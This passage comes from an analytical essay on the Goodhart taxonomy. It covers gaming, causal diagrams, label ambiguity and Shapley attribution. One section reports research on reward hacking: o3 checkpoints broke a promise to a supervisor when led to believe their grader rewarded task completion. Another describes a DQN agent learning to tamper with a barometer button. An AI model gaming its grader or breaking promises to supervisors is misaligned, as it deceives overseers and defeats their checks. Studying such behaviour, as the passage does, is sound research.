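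An agent's true value doesn't appear in b/c, so agents with middling values inflate their scores by as much as agents with extreme values. The failure would also have appeared even if the statistician had never selected anyone with a high score. This counts strongly against the claim that all gaming is extremal.

It is also the reverse of regressional failure with normal noise, where the correlation falls but the prediction rule still holds. Here the rule is wrong by a full point for everyone, but the correlation is unchanged because the same amount was added to every case. Whether Manheim and Garrabrant would count this as a Goodhart effect again depends on what they mean by a statistical relationship.

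Hennessy and Goodhart show that the statistician can correct the predictions completely by lowering the formula's intercept, in this example by 1. The agents keep gaming because the slope is still positive, so inflating the characteristic still raises their predictions. Each agent inflates it by 2, at a cost of 0.5, and gets the same prediction as if nobody could game the formula. If the cost depends on the percentage of inflation instead, agents inflate in proportion to their true values, and the statistician has to lower the slope.

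These corrections work because every agent finds it equally hard to inflate the characteristic. Suppose instead that half the agents inflate it by 2 and the other half can't inflate it at all, for reasons unrelated to their true values or outcomes. After the statistician corrects for the average inflation, the characteristic still has an independent error of plus or minus 1. Gaming has produced this noise, so the failure is partly regressional again.

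Gamba and Hennessy, in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart’s Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, study a case in which gaming does depend on the true value. A lender sets each borrower's interest rate from an estimated probability of repayment, and borrowers can inflate the data used to make the estimate. Gamba and Hennessy find that borrowers with better true scores game less, because they have less to gain.

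Suppose the lender recovers nothing after a default, the risk-free rate is zero, and a logistic model produces the estimate. Inflating a borrower's estimated chance of repaying from 50% to 60% then lowers the interest rate by 33 percentage points. The same inflation raises a 90% estimate to about 93% and lowers the rate by only 3.7 points. The error therefore depends on the goal, which would make it extremal by the criterion of dependence, but it is largest among the borrowers with the lowest true scores.

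Gamba and Hennessy also describe a remedy that would make no sense against ordinary noise. In one version of their model, each borrower either inflates the data by a fixed amount or doesn't. If all of them inflate it, the lender can subtract the effect from every score and predict as accurately as if gaming were impossible. In some cases, the lender therefore does best by making the published formula more sensitive to the data than ungamed data would justify, so that everyone games it.

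Gaming needs different remedies, which is a good reason to keep a separate name for it. This doesn't refute Manheim's view that gaming is one of the other types of failure with an agent as its origin, because the agents in both models raise the proxy without affecting the goal. That is metric manipulation, one of the three kinds of causal failure, except that agents carry it out.

### Gaming and improvement

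Agents who respond to a proxy don't always make it fail. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) treats each response as an intervention in a causal diagram. It calls a response improvement if it raises the true quality that the classifier predicts, and gaming if it changes only the prediction. It defines a classifier as encouraging improvement if the population's average quality is higher after agents respond than before, and as encouraging gaming otherwise.

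One of their examples is a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants learn this and start contributing more. If contributing makes people better programmers, the company has encouraged improvement. If better programmers simply tend to contribute more, the extra contributions leave skill unchanged, and the company has encouraged gaming. The applicants have the same motive and do the same thing in both cases.

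It is tempting to conclude that gaming occurs whenever the proxy doesn't cause the goal, but Miller and colleagues have a counterexample. It is a causal chain of three variables, which one can think of as practice, skill and contributions. Practice raises skill, skill raises contributions, and the company looks only at contributions. Applicants can change both how much they practise and how much they contribute, and the effect on skill depends on how the costs of the two interact:

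- If practising makes contributing cheaper, applicants do more of both. With one set of costs that fits the model, they raise contributions by 1.25 and practice by 0.5, and skill also rises by 0.5.
- If the two costs are unrelated, applicants raise contributions by 1 and don't change how much they practise, so skill stays the same.
- If practising makes contributing more expensive, applicants practise less. With costs the reverse of the first set, they raise contributions by 1.25 but cut practice by 0.5, and skill falls by 0.5.

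In all three cases the applicants want the job and the company wants skill, so a second agent with a different goal is always present. The result ranges from a gain to a loss, depending on the costs and the causal structure. This is the best argument for using "adversarial" to describe where a failure came from. An agent's response to the proxy gives the company reason to look for a failure, but doesn't establish whether there is one.

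Miller and colleagues also prove that designing a classifier to encourage improvement is as hard as working out which variables cause which. A regulator who worries about gaming must therefore also consider causal failure. But their framework doesn't cover every adversarial failure. The agent in the Campbell's-law model changes no variable and only decides which cases the regulator sees, so its gaming resembles regressional rather than causal failure.

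### A trained model as a tool or an agent

All these examples depend on being able to tell the regulator from the agent. This is harder when developers train a language model with rewards and the model learns to game the rewards. The developers are the regulator, and the reward is their proxy. If the model is just a tool produced by their optimization, its gaming is the developers' own regressional, extremal or causal failure, but if it pursues reward as a goal of its own, it is a second agent and the failure is adversarial.

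*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses the adversarial label only for a model that "actively manipulates the proxy". But an answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model may look the same whether the model that wrote it aimed at the flaw or training reinforced such answers.

An experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI offers a way to tell these apart. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what a model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, and checked whether its behaviour changed too. They further trained two copies of the model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards completing the task by any means, and the other's implied that it rewards honesty. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise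 to a supervisor.

They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run without safety training. With a late version, the copy trained to believe that the grader rewards task completion broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy trained to believe that the grader rewards honesty. With an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The differences between copies are more informative than the rates themselves, because both copies of the earlier version broke promises less often than that version had before the extra training. The researchers suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general.

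Like the test of keeping a proxy secret, this one changes what the model believes about the proxy and leaves the task alone. A model that had only acquired habits from past rewards should act much the same whatever it believes about the grader. The late version acted differently depending on that belief, so it fits the description of an agent that responds to a known proxy. In separate coding tests, the grader's supposed preferences also tended to influence the model more as training went on, while results for pairs of other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

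Training would then have produced something like a cobra effect, in which the developers' incentive becomes part of what the model wants. But Højmark and colleagues point out that their measure can't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim. Only the second kind of model has a goal, W, that is independent of the proxy. Both kinds have goals that differ from the developers', which is all the 2018 definition of adversarial failure requires.

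The experiment also makes it hard to classify a model as simply a tool or an agent. Højmark and colleagues measure how strongly a model seeks reward, and they expect this to vary with the kind of task. On the promise-breaking task, the gap between the two copies was 16 percentage points for the earlier version and 78 for the late one. The 2018 definitions include no threshold at which a model that responds to its grader becomes a second agent, so they leave unclear when its failures stop being the developers' own and become adversarial.

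## The case that the label depends on the analyst's causal model

The 2018 definitions do not specify whether a trained language model is its developers' tool or a second agent, so an analyst has to decide which it is before labelling its failures. The other labels may depend on similar decisions. If every Goodhart failure starts with a mistaken causal model, then its type describes the mistake, and analysts who start with different causal models may choose different labels.

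### Parents, children and siblings of the goal

A causal diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly influences. The names for positions in the diagram come from family trees. If the goal is basketball ability, a recruit's height is a parent of the goal, because being tall directly helps. The points he scored last season are a child of it. His shoe size is a sibling, because both depend on height. His shirt number is unconnected, although it may correlate with ability by chance in a small sample.

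These positions can be impossible to tell apart by observation. In the earlier example with V = C + A and U = C + B, the proxy U and the goal V are siblings with a correlation of 0.5. The same data could arise if U were a parent of V, with V equal to half of U plus noise of variance 1.5, or if U were a child of V, with U equal to half of V plus noise of the same variance. The table gives the expected value of V when someone either finds a case with U = 4 or takes a random case and raises U to 4.

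| Position of the proxy | Find a case with U = 4 | Raise U to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Parent of the goal | 2 | 2 |
| Child of the goal | 2 | 0 |
| Sibling of the goal | 2 | 0 |

By Garrabrant's test, raising U produces a causal failure in the last two rows but not in the first. Two analysts with the same data will therefore disagree about the label if they draw the arrow in different directions. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a software company is unsure which way the arrow runs between open-source contributions and skill. But raising U in a few cases will show which analyst is wrong.

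A proxy with no causal connection to the goal is harder to classify. Suppose a scout compares the ability of 20 players with 1,000 irrelevant facts about them. By chance, about one of these facts will have a correlation with ability stronger than 0.68 in either direction. If that fact is wearing a particular shirt number, giving the number to new recruits won't make them better players, which sounds like a causal failure. But choosing recruits who already wear it won't get the scout better players either, so the failure isn't limited to interventions. Choosing the proxy with the strongest correlation out of 1,000 is an example of the winner's curse, which *Goodhart Taxonomy* lists under regressional failure.

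### Structure, function and randomness

In 2025 the research group Convergence Analysis published a classification based entirely on mistakes about causal diagrams. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, by Mateusz, starts from a chain of three variables in which an intervention influences a target (the goal) and the target influences a measure of it. Someone who knew everything relevant about these links could in principle work out the best intervention, so Goodhart problems can come only from ignorance or limits on computation.

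The person or machine that intervenes can be wrong about three aspects of the diagram:

- Structure is the set of variables and the arrows between them. Researchers long suspected that amyloid plaques help to cause Alzheimer's disease, and developed drugs against them. If the plaques are only a symptom, removing them may do nothing for the patient.
- Function is the formula that gives each variable from its parents. Biologists expected an animal's metabolic rate to grow with the 2/3 power of its mass, until Max Kleiber's observations in the 1930s pointed to the 3/4 power. For an animal 1,000 times heavier than another, the old formula predicts a rate 100 times as high and Kleiber's predicts one 178 times as high.
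- Randomness is the distribution of the chance component in each variable. A planner who assumes that the severity of accidents has a light tail, when the tail is heavy, will prepare too little for the worst ones.

The typology crosses these aspects with three reasons the diagram can be wrong, giving nine combinations. In a learning failure, the diagram was already wrong when the agent learned it. In a transfer failure, it was right when the agent learned it, but the world had changed by the time the agent acted. In a non-interference failure, the agent's own action made it wrong by having effects through channels missing from the diagram.

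An appendix fits Garrabrant's four categories into this scheme:

| Garrabrant's category | What the agent got wrong | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | A direct arrow from the intervention to the measure | Any reason |
| Causal | Structure | Any reason |
| Extremal | Function | Any reason |
| Adversarial | Any aspect | The world changed between learning and acting |

One mistake can be both causal and adversarial, because "causal" and "extremal" describe what is wrong with the analyst's causal diagram, while "adversarial" describes why it is wrong. Hennessy and Goodhart's statistician, for example, estimates a formula from honest data and then publishes it. The formula had no effect on people's characteristics while the statistician was collecting the data. After publication, people inflate the characteristic that the formula rewards, so the statistician's diagram is missing an arrow from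 the formula to that characteristic. The mistake is causal because the diagram has the wrong structure, and adversarial because the true structure changed when people responded to the formula.

An adversary can also cause an error of function or randomness. Mateusz gives an example of an error of randomness, in which an agent treats some deviations as chance when an opponent has selected them, and so chooses precautions that fail. On this mapping, an adversarial failure can also belong to any of the other categories, which agrees with Manheim's view that every multi-agent failure is also a single-agent one.

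Causal and extremal failure are easier to keep apart, but only with a rule that the 2018 paper doesn't include. A variable's formula takes its direct causes as inputs, so an analyst who misses one of them also has the wrong formula. Mateusz pictures an agent that learns structure first, function second and randomness last, and suggests identifying which step failed. If an analyst always labels a failure by the earliest wrong step, no single mistake can be both causal and extremal.

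The reason given for a failure can depend on how complete the analyst's causal diagram is. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, someone builds so many windmills that they slow the wind, which seems to be a non-interference failure. Mateusz points out that, strictly speaking, nobody can change a causal diagram by acting on its nodes. The diagram only seems to break because it left out an arrow from the number of windmills to the speed of the wind. That causal link existed before anyone built anything, so an analyst with a fuller diagram would call the same case a learning failure.

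There is also disagreement about whether causal failure requires a mistake. Manheim and Garrabrant write that it requires neither uncertainty nor an incorrect understanding. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, published soon afterwards, Manheim calls it "always a mistake of understanding". Suppose the builder foresees that the wind will slow, calculates that the windmills will still pay, and goes ahead. The old relationship between the site's measured wind speed and its output has collapsed, so this is a causal Goodhart effect by the paper's definition. Under the 2025 typology it is not a failure, because a Goodhart failure occurs only if the agent, on learning the result, would see that another intervention was better.

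### Regressional failure as an arrow

The mapping's entry for regressional failure is its oddest. In Garrabrant's model, the noise is a random quantity added to the goal, and no arrow runs to it from the optimizer's choice. Mateusz argues that the noise can't be one of the diagram's random components, because nothing in the diagram influences those, whereas an optimizer that selects for noise must affect how much of it there is. Mateusz concludes that the noise must be a direct connection, bypassing the target, from the intervention to the measure.

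Taken at face value, this merges regressional failure with metric manipulation. When a coach puts recruits in thick-soled shoes to make them measure taller, a causal arrow also runs directly from the intervention to the measure. Missing an arrow is also an error of structure, the category to which the mapping assigns causal failure.

The argument does not account for how selection can change the noise among the selected cases without changing the noise in any one case. The optimizer picked cases whose errors were already high and did not raise those errors.

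One can defend the arrow by counting the choice of a case as the intervention. When the engineer tests 100 equally good algorithms, each has its score before he chooses one, and part of each score is luck. Choosing number 37 instead of number 12 changes the score he gets, including the luck, but leaves the true accuracy at 80%. In a diagram where "which algorithm" is a variable, the arrow from that variable to the score is therefore real. This reading also explains why a second test on fresh inputs corrects the estimate, since the luck in the second test does not exist until after the choice.

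Both diagrams of the 100 algorithms are accurate. One shows selection operating on noise, and the other has an arrow from the choice to the measure, but they predict the same scores. An analyst who uses the second can call the failure structural without getting any facts wrong.

A further difficulty is that the typology's definition of failure excludes plain regressional failure. With independent normal noise, the case with the highest proxy value is still the best choice, so an optimizer disappointed by the outcome would not have chosen differently. Mateusz similarly argues that misjudging noise that simply adds to the target is fairly harmless, because it doesn't affect which intervention is best. Excluding these cases is close to the proposal in *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* to reserve the law's name for failures beyond the error one should expect.

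### One omission, three labels

The 2018 paper includes cases in which the label follows from a mistaken causal diagram. In one group, the regulator ignores an additional cause of the proxy. The proxy is U = V + Y + N, where Y is the ignored cause and N is ordinary noise that the regulator knows about. Manheim and Garrabrant classify the result as worsened regressional failure if Y has the same kind of distribution as the error the regulator assumed, as model insufficiency if Y has a different distribution, and as a change of regime if Y involves some nonlinearity.

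In the next table, V and N are independent and normal with variance 1. A regulator who knows only about N expects V to be half of U, which would be 1 at U = 2 and 4 at U = 8.

| Ignored cause Y | Expected V at U = 2 | Expected V at U = 8 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal with variance 1 | 0.67 | 2.67 | Regressional, worsened |
| 10 in one case out of 1,000, otherwise 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | Extremal, model insufficiency |
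| 3 whenever V + N is above 3, otherwise 0 | 1.00 | 2.50 | Extremal, change of regime |

The regulator makes the same omission in every row, but the labels differ because they depend on what Y is like, which is a fact about the world. The labels also depend on the analyst's assumptions, because applying the word "same" in the rule requires a comparison with the error the analyst assumes the regulator made.

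The label in the second row changes if the regulator has used similar instruments before and expects one reading in 1,000 to be 10 points too high. The distribution of Y then matches the assumed error, so the failure at U = 8 is regressional, whereas it was extremal for the regulator who assumed normal error. The proxy, goal and ignored cause are the same for both regulators, and anyone who picks a case with U = 8 should expect a V of −1.

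The label still carries some information. The experienced regulator would prefer a case that scores 5.6, with an expected V of 2.7, to one that scores 8, and so would usually avoid the loss, while a regulator who assumes normal error would incur it. "Extremal" in this sense means that the loss would have come as a surprise, which depends on the regulator as well as the proxy.

A wrong diagram leads to causal failure only if the regulator uses it to intervene. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim gives the example of a government that kills the birds eating its crops without considering that the birds also eat other pests. He says that in such cases the action changes the causal structure, but in this example the structure stays the same. Birds ate pests before the campaign, and the government's diagram lacked an arrow for this, so Mateusz's description fits better. If the government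 had instead chosen to farm where there were few birds, the same wrong diagram would have led to a regressional or extremal failure.

A reader of Manheim's post asked whose model the distinction refers to when people give instructions to an AI system. Manheim answered with the example of a person who asks an AI for a glass of water. The AI knows that water can be ordinary or heavy, and serves equal amounts of each. The AI's causal model may be better than the person's, but the outcome is still disastrous for reasons the person had never heard of. If the label depends on a mistaken model, an analyst has to say whose model it is, and the 2018 definitions refer only to the regulator's.

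### The teacher's marks

In Manheim and Garrabrant's example of a teacher who changes test scores, the label depends on whether the teacher is the regulator or an agent, but a causal diagram can't show which. Either way, the teacher cuts the arrows that normally run into the altered scores, so those scores no longer depend on what the pupils have learned. (Manheim and Garrabrant note that if the teacher changes only some scores, the measure becomes less useful instead of useless.) To choose the label, an analyst must also know who is pursuing which goal.

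The same act can be both an adversarial failure and metric manipulation. Suppose a teacher raises six pupils' marks before a parents' evening, then uses the same marks at the end of term to decide who needs extra help. The head of the school also uses them, to see which classes are learning. For the head, the failure is adversarial, because someone else with different aims has corrupted the measure. (If the head had promised a bonus for high marks, it would be a cobra effect.) For the teacher, who has forgotten which marks are real, it is metric manipulation.

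In this case, two people each fall short of a goal: the head misjudges a class, and the teacher overlooks pupils who need help. Each shortfall has one label once the analyst has said whose it is, so the case isn't a counterexample to exclusivity. "Adversarial" is relative to the person whose shortfall is being labelled, just as "foreign" is relative to a country, and this doesn't make it arbitrary.

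### What sweetness stands for

A dispute in the comments on Garrabrant's 2017 post shows that the label also depends on what one takes the goal to be. Garrabrant gave the human taste for sugar as an example of extremal failure. A commenter, elizabeth, objected that the taste was a way of getting calories, which closely correlated with survival in ancestral conditions, so our ancestors would have benefited from packaged cakes. On this account, humans evolved an open-ended preference for something that is harmful in large amounts, and nobody has learned to trick the signal. elizabeth wanted to distinguish "hackable proxies" from accurate proxies for a badly modelled reality. On this view, a better example would be the bright colours of fruit, which indicated vitamins until modern breeding produced the colours without them.

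Garrabrant replied that the example worked because sugar did benefit those ancestors. The taste for sugar evolved when sugar was scarce, and the proxy stopped working when people became good at getting more. elizabeth disagreed that going beyond the range of one's data is a Goodhart failure. She would reserve the term for cases where proxy and goal diverge while one of them stays within its familiar range, as with artificial sweeteners, which break the link between sweetness and calories. Garrabrant agreed that a mismatch between old data and new conditions isn't always a Goodhart failure, but said it is one when the mismatch exists because the proxy is large, and the proxy is large because someone is optimizing for it.

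The exchange stemmed from different assumptions about what sweetness was a proxy for. elizabeth thought of it as a proxy for calories, while Garrabrant confirmed, when elizabeth asked, that he meant it as a proxy for what is good for a person.

| | Sweetness as a proxy for calories | Sweetness as a proxy for health |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar in very large amounts | No failure, because the calories are there | Extremal |
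| Artificial sweetener | Causal, because sweetness rises without calories | Depends on whether the eater needs the calories |

The two could have agreed on every fact of nutrition. They could have drawn the same diagram, with an arrow from sugar to sweetness, another from sugar to calories, and a curved relationship between calories and health. But they placed the goal at different nodes. Knowing which node is the goal is enough to determine the label in three of the four cells, while the fourth also requires one more fact about the eater.

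Choosing a goal does not resolve their disagreement about range. If extrapolation is not a Goodhart failure, as elizabeth held, much of the extremal category disappears. Other critics would similarly remove the regressional category.

### A dog with a barometer

Majka and colleagues ask whether a learning algorithm can fall into causal failure through an implicit model that nobody wrote down. They conclude that learning from data with a certain causal structure, without taking the structure into account, leads to a mismatch between the proxy and the true goal. They distinguish three structures: the classic confounding factor, a new one they call "mirror confounding", and a cascading structure adapted from earlier work. Each contains a goal, a proxy, the covariates that the model learns from and, in some cases, hidden variables.

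*Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2021) shows the role of the learner's model with a small experiment. An imaginary dog in Scotland wants to go for a walk and must decide whether to wear its coat. The weather depends on air pressure, which correctly predicts the next period's weather 90% of the time. The dog can't see the pressure, but it can see a barometer that matches the pressure 90% of the time. The barometer also has a button that makes its next reading high whatever the pressure is.

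Going out without a coat earns 8 points in sunshine and loses 8 in rain. Going out with a coat earns 4 in rain and loses 8 in sunshine. Waiting indoors loses 1 point per period, as does pressing the button. High and low pressure are equally likely in each period.

An honest high reading comes before sunshine 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so going out without a coat after one earns 5.12 points on average. After the dog presses the button, the reading carries no information, and going out without a coat earns 0 on average. A dog that waits for an honest high reading will wait one period on average and earn about 4.1 points per walk. A dog that presses the button whenever the reading is low, then goes out without a coat, will earn about 2.1. It would earn more, about 3.5, if it ignored the button and dressed according to the barometer.

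Ashton trained two standard algorithms ten times each. DQN learns off-policy, estimating the value of the best behaviour from stored experience, including experience from other ways of behaving. It pressed the button in all ten runs, with a mean reward of 2.05. A2C learns on-policy, only from its current behaviour. It learned to wait in all ten runs and earned 4.15. When the pressure was visible, neither algorithm settled on pressing the button.

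He then gave the pressure a 75% chance of persisting from one period to the next, which made the current weather informative too. A2C again found the best strategy every time. DQN pressed the button in every run, though in two of the ten it also took some account of the weather.

Ashton hypothesises that DQN mixes good results after honest high readings with disappointing ones after a press, because its store of experience doesn't record earlier actions. A learner that gives every high reading the same value will prefer pressing to waiting, because pressing always produces a high reading and waiting produces one only half the time. A2C may avoid this problem because its current strategy implicitly records whether it has been pressing. Ashton was surprised that A2C succeeded and left open whether its success was an artefact of this environment.

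Ashton classifies DQN's failure as causal, specifically metric manipulation. But an analyst with an incomplete record could label it differently. In the first version of the task, half of the high readings on which the button-pressing dog goes out come from the button. An analyst who sees only the readings and the weather will find sunshine after 66% of those high readings instead of 82%. The barometer will seem to have become noisier, so the analyst will label the failure regressional. If the analyst adds a column for the button, the label changes to causal.

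### Wrong diagrams

The two analysts of the dog's walks make different predictions about what happens if the dog stops pressing the button. One expects the barometer to remain unreliable and the other expects it to recover, so anyone can check which of them is wrong. The main reply to the claim that labels are relative to a model is that a label is false if the model it is derived from is false.

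*Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) defends a position that both supports and limits this reply. The paper studies equations that describe what would happen under every possible intervention. For example, low pressure causes a low barometer reading, but pushing the reading up will not raise the pressure. Once a modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are correct. However, the choice of variables is partly subjective, and no set is uniquely right. After a traffic accident, an engineer may blame the design of the road, and a psychologist may blame the driver's recent breakup. Both can be reasonable without disagreeing about the equations.

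Some choices of model are still better than others. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. If the model's only variables are the two throws and the breaking of the bottle, both throws count as causes. Adding variables for which rock hit the bottle singles out Suzy's. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that a model can distinguish between two candidate causes only if it contains a variable whose value depends on which one was at work. The button is such a variable in Ashton's experiment. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) also recommends including variables that describe the mechanism, particularly where there is more than one mechanism.

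A regulator can also learn from other people's behaviour that a diagram is wrong. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) studies a decision-maker who doesn't know at first which features affect the outcome and discovers them from people's strategic responses. The software company could announce that open-source contributions count, wait for applicants to contribute more, and measure whether their skill has risen.

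These replies answer most of the cases so far. The direction of a causal arrow, the missing link between birds and pests, and the unrecorded button are matters of fact, and an analyst who gets them wrong has mislabelled the failure. In the teacher case and the sugar dispute, the analyst only needs to name the regulator and the goal.

### Two correct diagrams of a nail factory

The label still depends partly on the analyst's causal model even when nobody's model is wrong. *Constructing Goodhart* uses the old story of Soviet factories that were told to produce as many nails as possible and made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The number of nails directly affects their total economic value, but so do their size and strength. A proxy is safe if it is a bottleneck, meaning that every causal path from the optimizer's actions to the goal passes through it. A planner can safely use the nail count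 to decide how many machines to buy, because the number of machines affects value only through the number of nails, but not to choose a mould, because the mould's shape also affects the nails' size.

Suppose each machine turns 1,000 grams of steel a day into nails. A nail of 5 grams or more is worth 1 rouble, and a lighter nail of w grams is worth (w/5)² roubles.

| Machines | Weight of each nail | Nails per day | Value in roubles |
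|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 g | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 5 g | 200 | 200 |
| 5 | 5 g | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 g | 1,000 | 40 |

Reducing each nail from 10 grams to 5 doubles the value, because the nails were needlessly heavy. *Constructing Goodhart* makes the general point that pursuing one measure does damage mainly in systems that people have already improved until every further gain causes a loss elsewhere. The factory reaches that point at 5 grams, and making the nails any lighter raises the count but lowers the value.

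Suppose a planner with one machine switches from the 5-gram mould to the 1-gram one and is surprised by the result. One analyst draws a diagram with four variables: mould, number, size and value. In this diagram, the planner saw the path from mould to value through number but missed the path through size. The planner was therefore wrong about the structure, which makes the failure causal on Mateusz's mapping.

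Another analyst's diagram includes only the mould and the value. In this diagram, the planner was right that the mould affects value but wrong to expect value to keep rising as the nails got lighter, because it peaks at 5 grams. This is an error of function, so the failure is extremal. Both diagrams correctly predict the value for every mould the planner could choose, so no experiment with moulds will show that either analyst is wrong.

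Halpern and Hitchcock hold that there is strong reason to accept a verdict if it stops changing as one adds more variables. They suspect that an added variable matters only when it changes the layout of the paths. Size does this, because it opens a second path from mould to value. Adding a variable along an existing path, such as the thickness of each nail, would not change the layout. By this standard, the structural verdict is the better one.

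However, applying the rule consistently would turn other extremal failures into causal ones. The curve V = h − 0.1h², a standard noise-free case of model insufficiency, is a benefit h minus a cost 0.1h². An analyst who makes benefit and cost separate variables can say that the regulator missed the path through cost. The analyst can do the same with any relationship that bends downwards. Mateusz's mapping therefore can't separate causal from extremal failure by itself, even with the rule about the earliest wrong step, because a change of variables can turn a mistake about the function into a mistake about the structure.

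Garrabrant's test, which compares sampling with intervening, avoids this problem because it requires no list of variables, but it does require cases to sample from. Suppose every existing factory uses the 5-gram mould and they differ only in their number of machines. A factory that makes 1,000 nails a day has five machines and produces 1,000 roubles of value. The planner's failure disappears under sampling, so it is causal. Now suppose every factory has one machine and they differ in their moulds. A factory that makes 1,000 nails uses the 1-gram mould and produces 40 roubles of value. The failure remains under sampling, so it is extremal, although the planner made the same change to the same machine.

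## Whether a fully specified model gives each failure one label

The analysts of the nail factory chose different labels because they had not settled which variables to include or which factories to compare. The best defence of exclusivity is that once an analyst has fixed the variables, their distributions, the possible actions and who takes them, each contribution to a failure may have one size and one label.

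### A noisy exam and a coaching course

Suppose a school admits the 5% of applicants with the highest exam scores. The goal, V, is how much an applicant has learned. The proxy, U, is the exam score, which equals V + N + C, where N is noise and C is the effect of coaching. V and N are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Half the applicants, knowing the admission rule, buy a coaching course that adds 2 points to their scores and teaches them nothing. On average, they have learned as much as the other half. The figures below follow from these assumptions, not from data on any real school.

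Let s be the standard deviation of V + N, which is 1 without noise and √2 with it, and let t be the score that exactly 5% of applicants exceed. Without coaching, the admitted applicants have an average V of φ(t/s)/(0.05s), where φ is the standard normal density. With coaching, half the applicants need a V + N of only t − 2, so the average of φ(t/s) and φ((t − 2)/s) replaces φ(t/s) in this formula.

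| What the score contains | Cut-off t | Average V of those admitted | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning only | 1.64 | 2.06 | – |
| Learning and noise | 2.33 | 1.46 | 0.60 |
| Learning and coaching | 3.28 | 1.77 | 0.30 |
| All three | 3.84 | 1.28 | 0.78 |

The separate losses add up to 0.90, but the joint loss is 0.78. Without noise, the coached half takes 99.5% of the places, so the school in effect chooses the top 10% of half the applicants instead of the top 5% of all of them. Noise reduces the loss from coaching in two ways. It spreads the scores out, so a 2-point advantage matters less and the uncoached get 3.3% of the places instead of 0.5%. It also makes high scores a weaker sign of learning, so the school loses less by passing over high scorers. In the noisy exam, coaching lowers the average V + N of those admitted by 0.25 standard deviations. Each standard deviation corresponds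 to only 0.71 points of learning, so coaching lowers their average learning by 0.18 points.

The size of coaching's contribution therefore depends on which fault the school removes first.

| Order of removal | Gain from removing noise | Gain from removing coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Coaching, then noise | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Noise, then coaching | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Average of the two orders | 0.54 | 0.24 |

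Each row accounts for the whole loss of 0.78, apart from rounding. Coaching is responsible for 23% of the loss in one order and 38% in the other, although the exam, the applicants and their motives are the same in both.

### Causes that interact

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how much of a disease is due to each of several risk factors. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* (Ferguson and O'Connell, 2024) gives an example in which an estimated 11.3% of strokes would be prevented if nobody smoked and 26.9% if nobody had high blood pressure. Removing both factors would prevent an estimated 37.5%, slightly less than the sum of 38.2%, because some strokes would be prevented by removing either factor alone.

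The school's two faults interact in the opposite direction. When the exam has both faults, about 0.12 of the loss disappears only if the school removes both. In either example, deciding which cause gets the shared part requires a rule.

The biologist Richard Lewontin explained the difficulty by separating two tasks in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first printed in 1974). One is to find out which of two mutually exclusive causes is behind a case, such as whether a patient's disorder comes from a single rare gene or from many common ones. The other is to divide a result among causes that produced it together. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick doesn't measure their contributions.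 Lewontin held that when causes interact, it is "conceptually impossible to assign quantitative values" to their parts in a single event.

An applicant with 1.5 points from learning, 0.5 from luck and 2 from coaching scores 4, which is above the cut-off of 3.84, so she gets in. Her score divides exactly into these three parts, but her admission does not. She would have missed a place without the luck and also without the coaching, so no fraction of her place is due to coaching alone.

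Statistics for the whole group have the same problem. Learning, noise and coaching each have a variance of 1, so each accounts for a third of the variance in scores. Noise and coaching are equal by this measure, yet noise alone causes the school twice as much loss as coaching alone. Lewontin made a similar complaint about studies of genes and environment, which divide up the variation in a trait rather than its causes.

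He also pointed out that such a division holds only for the population in which it was measured. In the exam without noise, the loss from coaching is 0.59 if a quarter of the applicants buy the course, 0.30 if half do, and zero if all do, because everyone's score then rises by the same amount. The loss differs even though an applicant who buys the course does the same thing for the same reason in all three cases.

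When each applicant has only one kind of error, whether the sizes add up can depend on how they are calculated. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example in which one exposure doubles the risk of cancer for 20% of workers, another triples it for a different 30%, and no worker has both. As shares of all the cancers that occur, the two exposures account for 11.1% and 33.3%, which add up to the joint fraction of about 44%. The fractions calculated separately are 16.7% and 37.5%, which add up to more than the joint fraction because the formula for each ignores the cancers due to the other exposure.

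This correction works because one worker's cancer doesn't prevent another's, but it fails for school admissions because places are limited. Suppose the exam measures the coached half of applicants perfectly except for the 2 points coaching adds, and noise affects only the uncoached half. The loss is then 0.50 with noise alone, 0.30 with coaching alone, and only 0.25 with both. When half the applicants are coached, noise lets more uncoached applicants past the high cut-off, and these applicants have learned slightly more on average than the coached applicants who get in. Adding noise first therefore increases the loss by 0.50, while adding it after coaching reduces the loss by 0.05, even though no applicant's score has both errors.

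### Averaging over the orders

The last row of the table of orders gives the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Each player's share is the average amount by which they change the result on joining, taken over every possible order of joining. With two players, coaching's share is ½(0.30 + 0.18), or about 0.24.

Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, apply the rule to causal diagrams. They start with a fixed diagram and two sets of data, such as a retailer's stock levels in two weeks, and replace the old mechanisms with the new ones one at a time. The effect of each replacement on the variable of interest depends on which mechanisms they have already replaced. The diagram alone therefore doesn't determine how much each mechanism contributed to the change, and they warn that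 dividing the change using a single order risks being arbitrary.

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions:

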